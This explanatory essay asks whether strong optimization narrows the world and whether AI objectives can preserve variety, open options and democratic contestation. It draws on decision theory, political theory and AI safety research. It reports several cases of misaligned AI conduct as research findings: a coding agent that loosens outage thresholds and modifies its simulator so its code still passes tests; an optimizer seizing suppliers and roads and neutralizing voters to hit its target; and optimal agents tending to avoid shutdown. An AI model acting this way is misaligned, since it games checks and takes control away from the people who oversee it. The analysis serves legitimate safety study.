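# Does strong optimization make the world predictable and uniform, and can AI targets protect disagreement?

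## Three kinds of variety a world can lose

In artificial intelligence (AI), optimization means searching among possible actions or designs for the ones that score best by some standard. Chess programs search among moves, and developers train a language model by adjusting billions of numbers until its answers score well. Since the 2000s, AI safety researchers have asked what a very strong optimizer would do to the world. Some expect it to make the world more predictable and uniform, since it would keep steering toward the few outcomes that score highest. Others attribute the loss of variety to the particular standard used, or to the way companies currently train AI systems. Disagreement among people is one kind of variety that could be lost, and political theorists have argued for much longer about what a society should do with disagreements that argument does not settle.

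A world can be predictable without being uniform, and vice versa, though much of the debate conflates the two. A world can also lose the ability to become different later, which neither word covers.

### Optimizers and what they maximize

An optimizer is a system that picks actions by how well their results score on an objective, which is a rule that gives every outcome a score. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) counts a system as an optimizer only if it internally searches through possible plans or outputs for those that score high on an objective the system itself contains. A bottle cap is not an optimizer, because it keeps water in the bottle without searching for anything, but the person who designed it was one.

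Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, uses a broader definition, which covers any physical system that tends to reach a small set of target states from a broad range of starting states, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it. A crew building a house fits this definition because it will replace a wall that someone removes overnight. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley also fits, though it does no searching. Writers on AI risk mostly mean the narrower sense, but the fear of a narrowing world owes much to this picture of many starting states leading to a few end states.

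Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed measuring an optimizer's strength in bits. The measure is the base-two logarithm of the number of all possible outcomes divided by the number at least as good as the one the optimizer got. In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), an optimizer that gets the second best of eight outcomes has landed in the top quarter, which is 2 bits. Each additional bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved.

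Actions seldom guarantee their results, so an optimizer also needs a way to score a gamble. The usual one is expected utility. Take the score, or utility, of each outcome, multiply it by the probability of that outcome given the action, and add up the products:

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

Here A is the action, o runs over the outcomes, P_A(o) is the probability of o if the agent does A, and U(o) is its utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry with the umbrella in hand is worth 5, getting wet 0, and walking dry with free hands 10. Taking the umbrella yields 5 for certain, while leaving it yields 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities are changed to 4, 2 and 8, their order stays the same, but leaving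 the umbrella now yields 4.4 and taking it yields 4, so the walker should leave it. An objective therefore has to specify how far apart the outcomes' utilities are, as well as their order.

### Ten towns and two school systems

In a hypothetical country of ten towns, each town runs either selective schools, which sort children by ability at age eleven, or common schools, which keep them together. An outcome is a full list of which kind each town runs, so there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible outcomes.

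Outcome uncertainty is how unsure someone is, beforehand, which list will come true. One measure of it is variance, which requires a number, such as the count of towns with common schools. Variance is the average squared distance of that number from its mean. If one coin toss decides for all ten towns, the count will be 0 or 10. The mean is 5, both results are 5 away from it, and the variance is 25. If each town tosses its own coin, the count will usually be near 5, and the variance is 2.5.

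Entropy depends only on how widely probability spreads over the outcomes, not on the distances between them. Wentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, explains it as the smallest average number of bits needed to report what happened, using a code that gives common events short signals, as Morse code gives the letter E a single dot. The formula is H = Σ p × log2(1/p), where p is the probability of each outcome. One fair coin for the whole country takes 1 bit to report, and ten separate fair coins take 10. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten takes only about 0.47 bits on average, because its result is easier to predict.

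So the single national coin has ten times the variance of the ten local coins and a tenth of the entropy. Whether optimization makes the world more predictable can therefore depend on the measure. Entropy is the more natural choice, because variance requires a numerical scale and whole worlds can't be placed on one. Uncertainty also depends on who is predicting. A minister who has already tossed the coin in private knows the result while the towns are still guessing.

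Variety within the world is how much the towns differ from one another in a single outcome. A simple gauge is the chance that two towns picked at random have different schools. Open options are the outcomes that the country can still reach from where it stands. The three quantities come apart as soon as the country's rules change:

| Arrangement | Entropy of the coming outcome | Chance that two towns differ | Outcomes still reachable |
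|---|---|---|---|
| A law freezes five towns on each system forever | 0 bits | 56% | 1 |
| One coin toss sets all ten towns for good | 1 bit before the toss | 0% after it | 2 before the toss, 1 after |
| All ten towns have common schools and vote again next year | 0.8 bits, if each town independently has a 99% chance of keeping them | 0% today | 1,024 |

The frozen country is as varied as ten towns with two choices can be, and it is completely predictable. The coin-toss country is uncertain but will be uniform whichever way the coin falls. In the voting country, every town has the same schools, and an observer who bets on no change will win about nine times in ten. Measured by entropy, it is slightly more predictable than the coin-toss country. But it is far more open, because next year's votes could produce any of the 1,024 lists.

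An optimizer whose utility is the number of towns with common schools would be indifferent between freezing the country at five and five, tossing one coin, and tossing ten, because each gives an expected count of 5. The differences between them would affect its choice only if its objective scored them.

Openness comes in degrees. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, distinguishes path dependence, in which past decisions make some later choices harder, from lock-in, in which a past choice rules out the alternatives. Ten towns that have built common schools and trained teachers for them face path dependence. A ban on selective schools would be lock-in if nobody could ever repeal it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) uses "lock-in" more loosely, for choices that become difficult to reverse. By that definition, the towns become a little more locked in with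 each school they build.

Losing variety can remove options later, which is one reason people confuse variety with openness. If no town has run selective schools for forty years, the teachers who knew how have retired, and the right to vote for such schools is worth less than it was. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) looks for lock-in partly by tracking the diversity of concepts in WildChat, a large collection of ChatGPT conversations. A decline in that diversity is a reason to suspect that options are closing. But someone who measured only diversity would wrongly conclude that the voting country is locked in and the frozen one is healthy.

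### What contestation adds

Now suppose a separate fair coin toss decides each town's schools every year. Entropy is 10 bits, the maximum for 1,024 outcomes. On average, half of all pairs of towns differ, and every list is possible again each year. This country has all three kinds of variety, but no parent can change anything, because petitions and marches don't affect the coin tosses.

The country lacks contestation, which is open challenge to a decision or value by people who have a real chance of changing it. The result must depend on their challenge. In *Minimalist Conception of Democracy*, Przeworski (1999) imagines a coin toss, repeated every term, that decides whether the rulers stay. Even this could keep the peace, because losers with a good enough chance in later rounds may do better by waiting than by fighting. But rulers whose survival does not depend on their conduct have no electoral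 reason to behave well. Voting gives them that reason, and in Przeworski's account winners also learn from the vote who would resist them and over what.

In *Classifying Political Regimes*, Alvarez, Cheibub and colleagues (1996) used a test of contestation that they could apply to 141 countries. Contestation exists, by their test, where an opposition has some chance of winning office through elections. The incumbents might lose, whoever wins takes office, and the losers can compete again. El Salvador's 1929 election fails the test because the dictator, who had announced that it would be free, decreed that troops would stand at the polling places "in case the Opposition wins". The uncertainty need not be large, but there must be some. Mexico let several parties compete when they wrote, but they found no contestation there because the ruling party was certain to win. Arturo Illia won in Argentina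 in 1963 with 26.2% of the vote, a result narrow enough that he might have lost.

Election results alone may not reveal whether a country passes. Alvarez and colleagues could not classify Botswana by their basic rules, because several parties competed without serious allegations of fraud, yet the same party had governed since independence. Nobody could know whether that party would leave office if it lost, until it lost in 2024 and left. An outside observer would face the same problem with ten towns that vote for common schools year after year.

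Pettit (2002), in *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain*, compares citizens to newspaper editors, which can help explain such quiet cases. Editors exercise control when they reject or rewrite an article, and when writers censor themselves to avoid that. They also control an article they leave untouched, because they could have stopped it. Parents who never challenge their town council may therefore still control it, as long as a challenge would have some chance of success.

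Pettit and Przeworski disagree about what a challenge appeals to. For Pettit, it appeals to reasons that the whole community accepts as relevant, even if people weigh them differently. Przeworski thinks that conflicts of values and interests remain after every argument has been made, and that counting votes then authorizes coercion. If Przeworski is right, an AI system could not determine from any list of agreed reasons which challenges ought to succeed.

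Writers on automated decisions often use a narrower notion, contestability. Suppose a program refuses a girl a place at a selective school. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) separates two things her parents might want. One is recourse, where they accept the refusal as correct and look for something she could change, perhaps a test score. The other is to contest the refusal, arguing that it was wrong and trying to get it reversed. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) adds a distinction between having enough information to start a review and having enough to overturn the decision. Parents who can always get a review but never a reversal can do little more than complain.

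*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) sets a more demanding standard: an impartial second look within a set time, a duty to respond to substantial points, and a public register of appeals and resulting rule changes. The rule changes matter here because some parents object to selection at eleven itself, and an appeal over one child's place does not end selection.

### The two questions in dispute

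Does strong optimization reduce uncertainty about outcomes, variety within the world, open options or contestation? Can a target (the objective, constraints or written principles an AI system is meant to pursue or respect) protect them?

Some think that optimization inherently narrows the world. They can cite Wentworth, who splits expected utility maximization into making the world more predictable and making it resemble a particular model. Critics reply that the effect depends on the objective, since a strong optimizer that aimed to keep the ten towns different would keep them different. Others blame current training methods. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) collects evidence that tuning language models after their initial training makes their output less diverse. In the worst case, called mode collapse, a model concentrates on a few answers even though others are as good.

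Proposals for protection differ in what they would protect. Impact measures penalize an AI system for changing what it or others can still reach. Arguments from option value favour keeping choices open while there is still something to learn. Others would resolve disagreement, or at least aggregate it fairly. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys what social choice theory can contribute to that. Agonists, such as the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, hold that political conflict never ends and that people should fight it as adversaries who accept each other's legitimacy.

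Some researchers want to build disagreement into AI systems. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) rejects the idea that a lack of consensus is a failure to correct, and *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) calls for chatbots that keep conflicts of values visible instead of echoing the user. Sceptics doubt that a strong optimizer could be trusted with contestation as its goal, since staging challenges might be easier than letting them succeed.

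## The view that optimization narrows the world by its nature

People who hold this view claim that pursuing almost any objective narrows the world, and that the narrowing gets worse as the optimizer gets stronger. They do not assume that the optimizer dislikes variety. They argue first from what optimization is, then give reasons why the narrowing should spread from the few things an objective mentions to the things it omits, and from there to other people.

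### Hitting a small target

Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* rests on the idea that an observer who thinks an agent is powerful, and knows something about its preferences, should expect the world to end up somewhere high in those preferences. A passenger in a strange city, for example, can predict that a taxi driver will reach the airport without being able to predict any of the turns. An optimizer that exerts 20 bits has reached the best millionth of the possible outcomes, and one that exerts 30 bits has reached the best billionth. So the stronger an optimizer is, the fewer outcomes an observer who knows its preferences has to expect.

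Flint's *The ground of optimization* also describes how an optimizing system can erase the differences between starting points. One of its examples is a program that computes the square root of two by repeatedly correcting a guess. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, it still prints the same digits at the end. Flint measures the strength of such a system partly by the disturbances it can withstand. A barrier stops a ball that is rolling into a valley, but a robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom would lift the ball over the barrier. The stronger system reaches the same result despite more kinds of interference, and on this view a person who objects to the result is one more kind of interference.

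Neither definition implies that everything becomes orderly. Yudkowsky imagines a switch that decides whether the world survives. Forcing it into the right position removes one bit of uncertainty about the switch, and the second law of thermodynamics then requires a bit of entropy to go somewhere else, perhaps into a photon of waste heat. Optimizers move disorder from the variables they care about into the others. If an agent cared equally about every photon, it could not optimize at all. So the definitions support a claim about the variables in the objective, but extending that claim to the whole world needs further argument.

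### From utility to description length

Wentworth's *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* gives the idea of a small target a mathematical form that covers every expected utility maximizer. Suppose someone reports outcomes in a code designed for a model of the world, q. An outcome to which the model gives probability q(x) takes log2(1/q(x)) bits to report. Now choose the model so that better outcomes are more probable:

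q(x) = 2^U(x) / Z

Here U(x) is the utility of outcome x, and Z is the sum of 2^U(x) over all outcomes. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Reporting x takes log2 Z − U(x) bits. Since Z is constant, each extra unit of utility shortens the report by one bit, so maximizing expected utility is the same as minimizing the average length of the report.

The real outcomes occur with probabilities p(x), which depend on what the optimizer does. The average report is therefore Σ p × log2(1/q) bits long. Adding and subtracting Σ p × log2(1/p) splits it in two:

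Σ p × log2(1/q) = Σ p × log2(1/p) + Σ p × log2(p/q)

The first term on the right is the entropy of the outcome. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the real distribution p is from the model q and is zero only when they match. Neither term can be negative. An expected utility maximizer can therefore shorten the report by making the world more predictable or more like the model.

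The country of ten towns shows how the terms trade off. If utility is the number of towns with common schools, the model gives each town an independent two-thirds chance of having them, and log2 Z is 15.85.

| Arrangement | Entropy (bits) | KL divergence (bits) | Average report (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten separate fair coins | 10 | 0.85 | 10.85 |
| One fair coin for the whole country | 1 | 9.85 | 10.85 |
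| Five towns frozen on each system | 0 | 10.85 | 10.85 |
| Each town has a two-thirds chance of common schools | 9.18 | 0 | 9.18 |
| All ten towns have common schools for certain | 0 | 5.85 | 5.85 |

The optimizer can do better than match the model exactly. An average of utilities can never exceed the highest of them, so an optimizer free to choose any distribution will put all the probability on the top-scoring outcomes. Here there is only one such outcome, so the best row has zero entropy.

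In a comment on *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah showed how the drop in description length grows with the number of things an agent can build. If an agent could only ever build ten paperclips, describing its world might take 100 bits before it started and 1 bit after it finished. If it could build 10^100 paperclips, its world would have to be enormous and might take 10^101 bits to describe at the start, but still only 1 bit at the end. The figures are invented, but they capture well the fear that optimization will leave a world of one thing repeated, which is very easy to describe.

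The equation supports a weaker conclusion than the paperclip example might suggest. The first three rows of the table differ by as much as 10 bits of entropy, yet the optimizer is indifferent among them. Optimization can also shorten the description very little when many outcomes tie for the top score. In one counterexample, a fully optimized world still takes 99.58 of the original 100 bits to describe. Wentworth also shows that an observer can hold the entropy term fixed by describing the world differently. If an agent chooses whether a coin or a die will set some quantity, the observer can include both the coin's and the die's results in the description. The entropy is then the same whichever the agent picks, and the KL term reflects the whole effect of its choice. How much of an agent's effect counts as making the world predictable therefore depends partly on what the observer includes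 in the description.

### What happens to variables the objective omits

Nobody can yet write down everything people care about, so any objective a designer gives an AI system will leave some of it out. The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, argued that a system whose objective depends on only some of its variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may hate the solution. Russell compared this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

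The mechanism is competition for resources. Suppose an AI planner divides thirty teaching hours a week among subjects, and its objective counts only scores in reading and arithmetic. Any hour spent on music could be used to raise one of those scores instead, so music gets none. If all ten towns use the planner, all ten lose their orchestras and become more alike, even though the objective doesn't reward similarity. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model this kind of case with limited resources and an AI objective that covers only some of the attributes a person values. They prove that if an agent keeps raising such a score and settles anywhere, it settles where the omitted attributes are at their minimum. The result depends on competition. The planner has no reason to repaint the school doors, because doing so wouldn't free any resources for raising scores,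 so Russell's "often" should stay in the claim.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how complete an objective must be to stay safe. In their model, a designer's true reward function scores outcomes by what the designer wants, but the agent receives only an approximation of it. The agent knows its environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected score on the approximation.

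They define a catastrophe as any performance below a threshold V that lies between two baselines. The first is the best an agent could do while knowing nothing about the environment or the designer's wishes. They illustrate this with a robot that has an untrained network, which falls over and lies there, useless but harmless. The second is how a superintelligent robot would perform if it maximized an arbitrary reward, such as the output of a randomly initialized network. It would do all it could to bring about outcomes that score highly, and these might look nothing like the present world.

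Their first theorem sets a minimum on the information that the approximation must carry about the true reward if the agent is to stay above the threshold:

bits needed ≥ (1/a) × D

Each outcome has some chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried. The number a is the highest of these chances. D is the KL divergence between two biased coins, one that lands heads with probability V and another whose probability of heads is slightly above the value of the arbitrary-reward baseline. Roughly, D grows with the information needed to pick out one safe outcome. The factor 1/a appears because most safe outcomes will turn out to be unattainable, so the designer has to list many alternatives.

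How alarming this is depends on the numbers assumed. With a threshold of 0.5, a second coin at 0.01 and attainability of one in a million, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits, less than a typical phone photograph. Marklund and colleagues get a prohibitive figure by supposing that a single safe outcome might take terabytes to specify and that the list might need millions or billions of them. The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. A second theorem relaxes this by allowing known groups of outcomes that share the same value. But if a capable agent could reliably reach one broad group, such as all outcomes where the electricity grid runs much as it does today, the factor 1/a would shrink to about one.

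Their own example is a coding agent for an electricity company that earns its score by keeping outages low and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, then modifies the simulator so that its code still passes. This raises the risk of a huge blackout, and it takes competence to do, since an agent that made random changes would probably never get one accepted.

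The third theorem matters most for the view that strength itself is the danger. It concerns an agent that is penalized for moving away from the harmless, uninformed policies. However few bits the designer supplies, some approximation and some level of optimization pressure let the agent do better than the harmless baseline, provided that some uninformed policies turn out better than others. An incomplete objective that is catastrophic under strong optimization can therefore be useful under weak optimization. Marklund and colleagues restrict these results to an objective that stays fixed, and they leave open whether the results apply to systems that developers train and then deploy with frozen parameters. The results also concern lost value rather than lost variety, and a ruined world could still be highly varied.

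### Why a modest goal still rewards control

Russell's claim looks weakest when the objective is ordinary. An AI that must make as many widgets as possible has a use for all the steel in the world, but one that must make 15 a day seems not to, and might simply do its job. Some AI safety researchers reply that the second AI also has a reason to seek control, because real production varies from day to day.

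Let v be the number of widgets made in a day, and let the AI's utility be −(v − 15)², which is highest at exactly 15. Write m for the expected number, E[v]. Since v − 15 equals (v − m) + (m − 15), squaring and averaging gives

E[(v − 15)²] = E[(v − m)²] + 2(m − 15) × E[v − m] + (m − 15)²

The middle term is zero, because v is on average neither above nor below its own mean. The first term is the variance of v. Reversing the signs gives the result:

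E[−(v − 15)²] = −var(v) − (E[v] − 15)²

An ordinary, well-run factory can bring the last term to zero by averaging 15. The variance term rewards making the same number every day, which ordinary factories never do.

Suppose that under normal management the factory makes 12, 15 or 18 widgets with equal probability, because deliveries run late and machines break. The variance is 6, so with a squared penalty for missing 15, the AI's expected utility is −6. With spare machines and a private stock of steel, output might be 14, 15 or 16, and the utility would rise to −0.67. With control of the suppliers, the power station and the roads, the factory might make 15 on ninety-nine days in a hundred and 14 on the other, for a utility of −0.01. The AI would even prefer a guarantee of 14 every day, which scores −1, to the normal factory, which averages 15 but scores −6. Any smooth utility that peaks at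 15 falls on both sides, so spread around 15 always lowers expected utility. The incentive continues after the fifteenth widget is made, because an agent that is not quite sure of its count has a reason to build cameras and check again.

Under the same formula, the three options for the ten towns no longer score equally if the optimizer's goal is exactly five towns with common schools instead of as many as possible. Freezing the country at five and five scores 0, tossing ten coins scores −2.5 and tossing one coin scores −25, so the optimizer would freeze the country. A modest goal can therefore lead an optimizer to eliminate uncertainty and close options while leaving the world as varied as before.

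How far the AI would go depends on how much utility it loses by taking control. Moving from normal management to spare machines gains 5.33 units of utility. Taking over the suppliers and the roads gains only another 0.66, and everything beyond that can gain at most 0.01. If the objective included even a small penalty for seizing a road, the AI would stop early. The argument is strong only where the objective doesn't penalize control, so it depends on Russell's point about omitted variables.

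### Rivals and voters as disturbances

Once the machines are reliable, most of the remaining variance comes from other agents. Suppose that on any day there is a 1% chance that a rival company, a government or another AI shuts down the factory, even though it has secured its suppliers and roads. A day with zero widgets scores −225, so this risk lowers the expected score by about 2.25, more than 200 times the 0.01 lost to the factory's own unreliability. An AI that could take over the world would also have to consider that a rival might be able to, and it is hard to see how it could rule that out without taking over first. Most people would be potential obstacles too, since few nations would tolerate a machine that limited their power.

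The argument applies especially to contestation. People can contest a result only if they have a real chance of changing it, and that chance means variance in whatever they could change. If the parents in ten towns can overturn the split of five and five at the next vote, an optimizer with a target of five cannot reach its best score. It gains by making their votes ineffective, even if its target includes nothing else about schools. It could leave them free to argue, paint and worship as they liked, as long as nothing they did affected the count.

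This does not establish that restraint always benefits an AI. People who find that their votes no longer count may strike or sabotage, which makes outcomes more variable, but they also repair the machines and notice faults the AI has missed. Whether the AI gains more from subduing them or cooperating with them depends on how strong it is. People who think optimization narrows the world by its nature expect a strong enough optimizer to need nobody's help, and they can cite theorems on power-seeking that establish a related conclusion for many possible objectives under stated conditions.

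### Agents that minimize surprise

Several research teams have trained agents in small simulated worlds only to make their surroundings predictable. These agents reduce entropy because their designers built them to, so they illustrate a drive toward predictability but do not prove that other objectives produce one.

*SMIRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019) trains an agent by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The agent keeps a running statistical model of the situations, or states, it has met so far in the current game. After each move its reward is log p(s), where p(s) is the probability the model gave the new state s before being updated to include it. More familiar states therefore bring higher rewards, and the total reward is highest when the states have the least entropy. The negative of log p(s) is the length of Wentworth's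 report, except that the model comes from the agent's own history instead of from a utility function.

In Tetris, falling blocks pile up unless the player completes rows. This agent learned to play almost perfectly without ever receiving a score, because a nearly empty board keeps looking the same while a rising pile is always new. In the shooting game Doom, it learned to dodge fireballs. It also learned to make a simulated humanoid brace itself at the edge of a cliff and stay on a pedestal while objects flew at it. Agents that sought novelty did badly in the same worlds, building ever stranger piles of blocks and sending the humanoid off the cliff.

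Berseth and colleagues could also choose what the agent treated as familiar. When they filled its memory with pictures of a Tetris board in a checkerboard pattern, it arranged the falling blocks toward that pattern. This is a small example of an agent making the world look like a given model.

The method works best where disorder arises by itself. In Tetris, the surprise minimizer's entropy was 11.9 units below a random player's, and a novelty seeker's was only 1.5 above it, because the falling blocks already supply most of the novelty. In the Atari game Berzerk, the figures were 2.9 below and 17.2 above. An agent that does little in Berzerk already meets few surprises, so Berseth and colleagues expected their method to do poorly on most Atari games. A surprise minimizer does not always take the least surprising next step. In a simulated haunted house, it learned to search for doors whose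 position changed every game, accepting more surprise early to reach a safe room. It found that strategy only after the researchers added a bonus for exploring.

An agent that sees only part of its world can avoid surprise more easily, by staying where nothing happens. Researchers call this the dark-room problem. In *Information is Power* (2021), Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues addressed it with an agent called IC2, which tracks its beliefs about things it can't currently see. Its reward is the negative KL divergence between its present belief and the average of its beliefs so far in the game. An object that moves while unseen keeps those beliefs spread out, so hiding from it doesn't help.

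Their main test world has two rooms. The left one is empty, and particles drift around in the right one. The agent sees only a small area around itself and can permanently stop a nearby particle by "tagging" it.

| Agent | Share of particles stopped | Entropy of the particles' positions |
|---|---|---|
| IC2 | 95% | 0.22 |
| Surprise minimizer that models only what it observes | 25% | 1.52 |
| Agent that seeks information about the hidden state | 0% | 1.95 |
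| Random actions | 61% | 1.19 |
| Script with full knowledge of the world | 98% | 0.13 |

The agent that models only its observations often hides in the empty room, where what it sees is predictable, but it leaves the particles less predictable than random actions would. The information seeker finds the particles and watches them but never stops one. Only IC2 both seeks out moving particles and stops them. In a larger version of the rooms, it stopped 58% of the particles, against 27% for random actions. In a Doom arena, it killed 28.2 monsters per game, as many as an agent trained on the game's real score and twice as many as random play. Its objective did not include killing monsters, but they were the hardest thing in the arena to predict.

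Rhinehart and colleagues write that if several robots with this kind of objective shared a space, each would probably learn to trap or disable the others. They add that such a robot might learn to trap or destroy living things near it, unless it estimated that cooperation would reduce its uncertainty more. They tested neither case, but describe both as settings where deploying the method might be undesirable.

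Later work treats the drive to reduce surprise as one motive among several. In *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024) found that a surprise minimizer learned to catch randomly moving butterflies in a field but stood still in a static maze. A surprise maximizer found its way through the maze but avoided the butterflies. Their agent chooses between the two objectives for each game, favoring the one that moves entropy further from the level random actions would produce. It solved the maze and caught more than half of the butterflies in a large field. In a small field, where random movement already caught most of them, it learned to leave them alone.

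Hugessen and colleagues also trained agents on the ordinary scores of several simplified Atari games, which provides rare evidence of how an objective that doesn't itself reward order affects entropy. In Seaquest, Space Invaders and Asterix, those agents ended up with about the same entropy as agents that chose actions at random.

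## The view that the objective decides, not the strength of the optimizer

People who think the objective decides how predictable and uniform the world becomes would not be surprised that agents trained to score well in Atari games left some games as disordered as random play did. They think optimization makes high-scoring outcomes more likely, but only the objective determines whether those outcomes are few, alike or certain. An objective can exclude very little or reward variety, and they expect a strong optimizer to pursue such an objective as thoroughly as it would pursue making paperclips.

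### An objective that excludes very little

The simplest case comes from a commenter called localdeity on *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*. Suppose that describing the world takes 100 bits, so that it has 2^100 possible states. An agent hates 2^98 of them, chosen at random, and likes all the others equally. The liked states make up three quarters of the total, and reporting which of them has occurred takes

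log2(3/4 × 2^100) = 100 − 0.42 = 99.58 bits

Three quarters of all outcomes are as good as the best one, so the agent gains nothing by narrowing the outcomes further, however intelligent it is. By Yudkowsky's measure, it can never exert more than 0.42 bits of optimization. That measure makes part of the opposing claim true by definition, because an optimizer counts as strong only if it hits a small target, and the objective sets how small the target can be.

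Wentworth accepted the example and thought it a merit of the theory, since such an agent is easy to satisfy and takes little from other agents. In reply, localdeity pointed out that narrowing is a poor guide to effort. Anyone can type 100 digits of their own choosing, which picks out one of 10^100 strings. Raising one's fortune to exactly a trillion dollars picks out only one of about 10^12 amounts, but is far harder. Another commenter imagined someone who wants a wall with as many cubbyholes as possible, where every added hole makes the wall more intricate. Wentworth answered that one could choose a code that gives smooth walls even longer descriptions. The mathematical result then still holds, but a more elaborate world can have the "shorter description", so the result gives little support to the fear of uniformity.

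The example has two weaknesses. First, the agent doesn't protect the variety it tolerates. If one of the liked states is slightly easier to reach, and the agent gives any weight to effort, it will go there every time. Second, localdeity conceded that most real utility functions are probably much more constraining. For example, only a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange the atoms in a human body make a living person.

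### How curvature sets the attitude to variance

Eliminating variance helped the widget factory in the previous section because its utility fell on both sides of 15. Under other objectives, the same variance affects utility differently. The table compares a sure output of 15 with an even chance of 10 or 20, which has the same average.

| Utility of making v widgets | Sure 15 | Even chance of 10 or 20 | Preference |
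|---|---|---|---|
| −(v − 15)² | 0 | −25 | The sure 15 |
| v | 15 | 15 | Indifferent |
| v² | 225 | 250 | The gamble |

What matters is the way the utility curve bends. If m is the average output, then

E[U(v)] ≈ U(m) + ½ × U″(m) × var(v)

Here U″ is the second derivative, which is negative where the curve bends downward, zero where it is straight and positive where it bends upward. The formula is exact for all three objectives in the table. The variance is 25, and U″ is −2, 0 and 2, so the gamble changes expected utility by −25, 0 and +25. A more capable optimizer can raise or lower the variance more, but its capability doesn't change the sign of U″.

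An upward bend in the utility function gives limited protection, because the agent accepts uncertainty only when it can't get the best result for certain. The agent with utility v² prefers the gamble to a sure 15, but it would prefer a sure 20 to both, since that scores 400.

An objective that rewards variance doesn't necessarily reward variety either. Suppose an optimizer maximizes the squared difference between the number of common-school towns, out of ten, and five. This reverses the score that favoured freezing the country at five and five. The optimizer would now choose one national coin toss over ten separate tosses or a freeze, and every town would end up with the same schools. Imposing common schools everywhere without a toss would score just as well, because ten and zero are equally far from five.

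### Diminishing returns across kinds

An objective can reward variety within the world directly if each additional unit of one kind of thing is worth less than the last. Suppose an optimizer has 100 units of resources to divide among four kinds of art, and its utility is the sum of the square roots of the amounts:

- 25 units for each kind: 4 × √25 = 20
- 100 units for one kind: √100 = 10

If all 100 units are going to one kind, moving a single unit to a neglected kind loses about 0.05 and gains 1. The optimizer keeps moving units until the last unit in each kind adds the same value. With 10,000 units it would put 2,500 into each of the four kinds, so greater resources do not make it specialize. Nor do unequal weights. If the first kind has three times the weight of each of the others, the best division of 100 units is 75 for the first and about 8.3 for each of the rest. With a linear objective,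 however, even a 1% difference in weight would send all 100 units to the favoured kind.

This is probably the best argument for the view that the objective decides. The optimizer searches as hard as any other, yet the result is a mixture. But the square roots protect only the kinds of art listed in the objective. A fifth kind that competes for the same 100 units gets nothing, just as music got nothing from the planner that counted only reading and arithmetic.

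The objective also has to apply diminishing returns to the things people want varied. If the planner maximizes the sum of the square roots of the hours spent on reading, arithmetic and music, it will give each subject ten of the thirty weekly hours. Schools will still teach music, but all ten towns will have the same timetable. To keep the towns different from one another, the objective would have to reward differences between them.

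### What most objectives have in common

Some theorems suggest that it is possible to predict an agent's behaviour without knowing its objective, which should be impossible if the objective decides everything. The best known are in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), which studies agents that move among a finite set of states and always follow the best policy for their reward function.

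The paper defines an agent's power in a state roughly as the average reward it could obtain from there, over many possible reward functions. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever can expect a reward of 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one can expect 2/3, because it gets the higher of two random numbers. By this definition, an agent with more options has more power.

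The main argument works by swapping rewards. Suppose a left-hand road leads to place A, and a right-hand road leads to a choice between B and C. If a reward function makes A the best place, swapping the rewards of A and B gives another reward function under which the agent should go right. Every reward function that favours the left therefore has a partner that favours the right. Those that make C best also favour the right, so more reward functions favour the right than the left. Turner and colleagues prove this for whole sets of possible futures. Their results imply that agents which care about average reward over the long run tend to avoid being shut down, since shutdown is a single state and staying active usually leads to many. In Pac-Man, for instance, the player should avoid the ghosts under most reward functions, even though most of these functions are nothing like the game's real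 score.

Suppose an optimizer in the ten towns can either sign a law freezing one particular list of schools forever or wait and settle on any of the other 1,023 lists. If its utility function gives every list a different score, and every way of assigning the scores to the lists is equally likely, it should wait in 1,023 cases out of 1,024. Most objectives therefore appear to reward keeping options open.

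But the optimizer waits only so that it can reach the outcome it ranks highest. Turner and colleagues note that no reward function makes it strictly better to keep alternating between two places than to stay in one of them. Once the optimizer can put the best list into effect, it has no reason to keep the other 1,023 available.

The options are also the agent's own. It could keep all 1,024 lists within its reach by taking the power to set school policy from the town councils, which would then have no options. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but add that nobody yet formally understands if, when or why such policies would disempower those agents. Impact measures such as attainable utility preservation are meant to discourage such gains in power. Whose options grow depends on the objective, though, and an AI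 could instead aim to widen people's choices. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (2021) infers from the theorem that having more choices probably helps an agent whose goals are unknown, which suggests that such an AI could assist people without knowing their goals.

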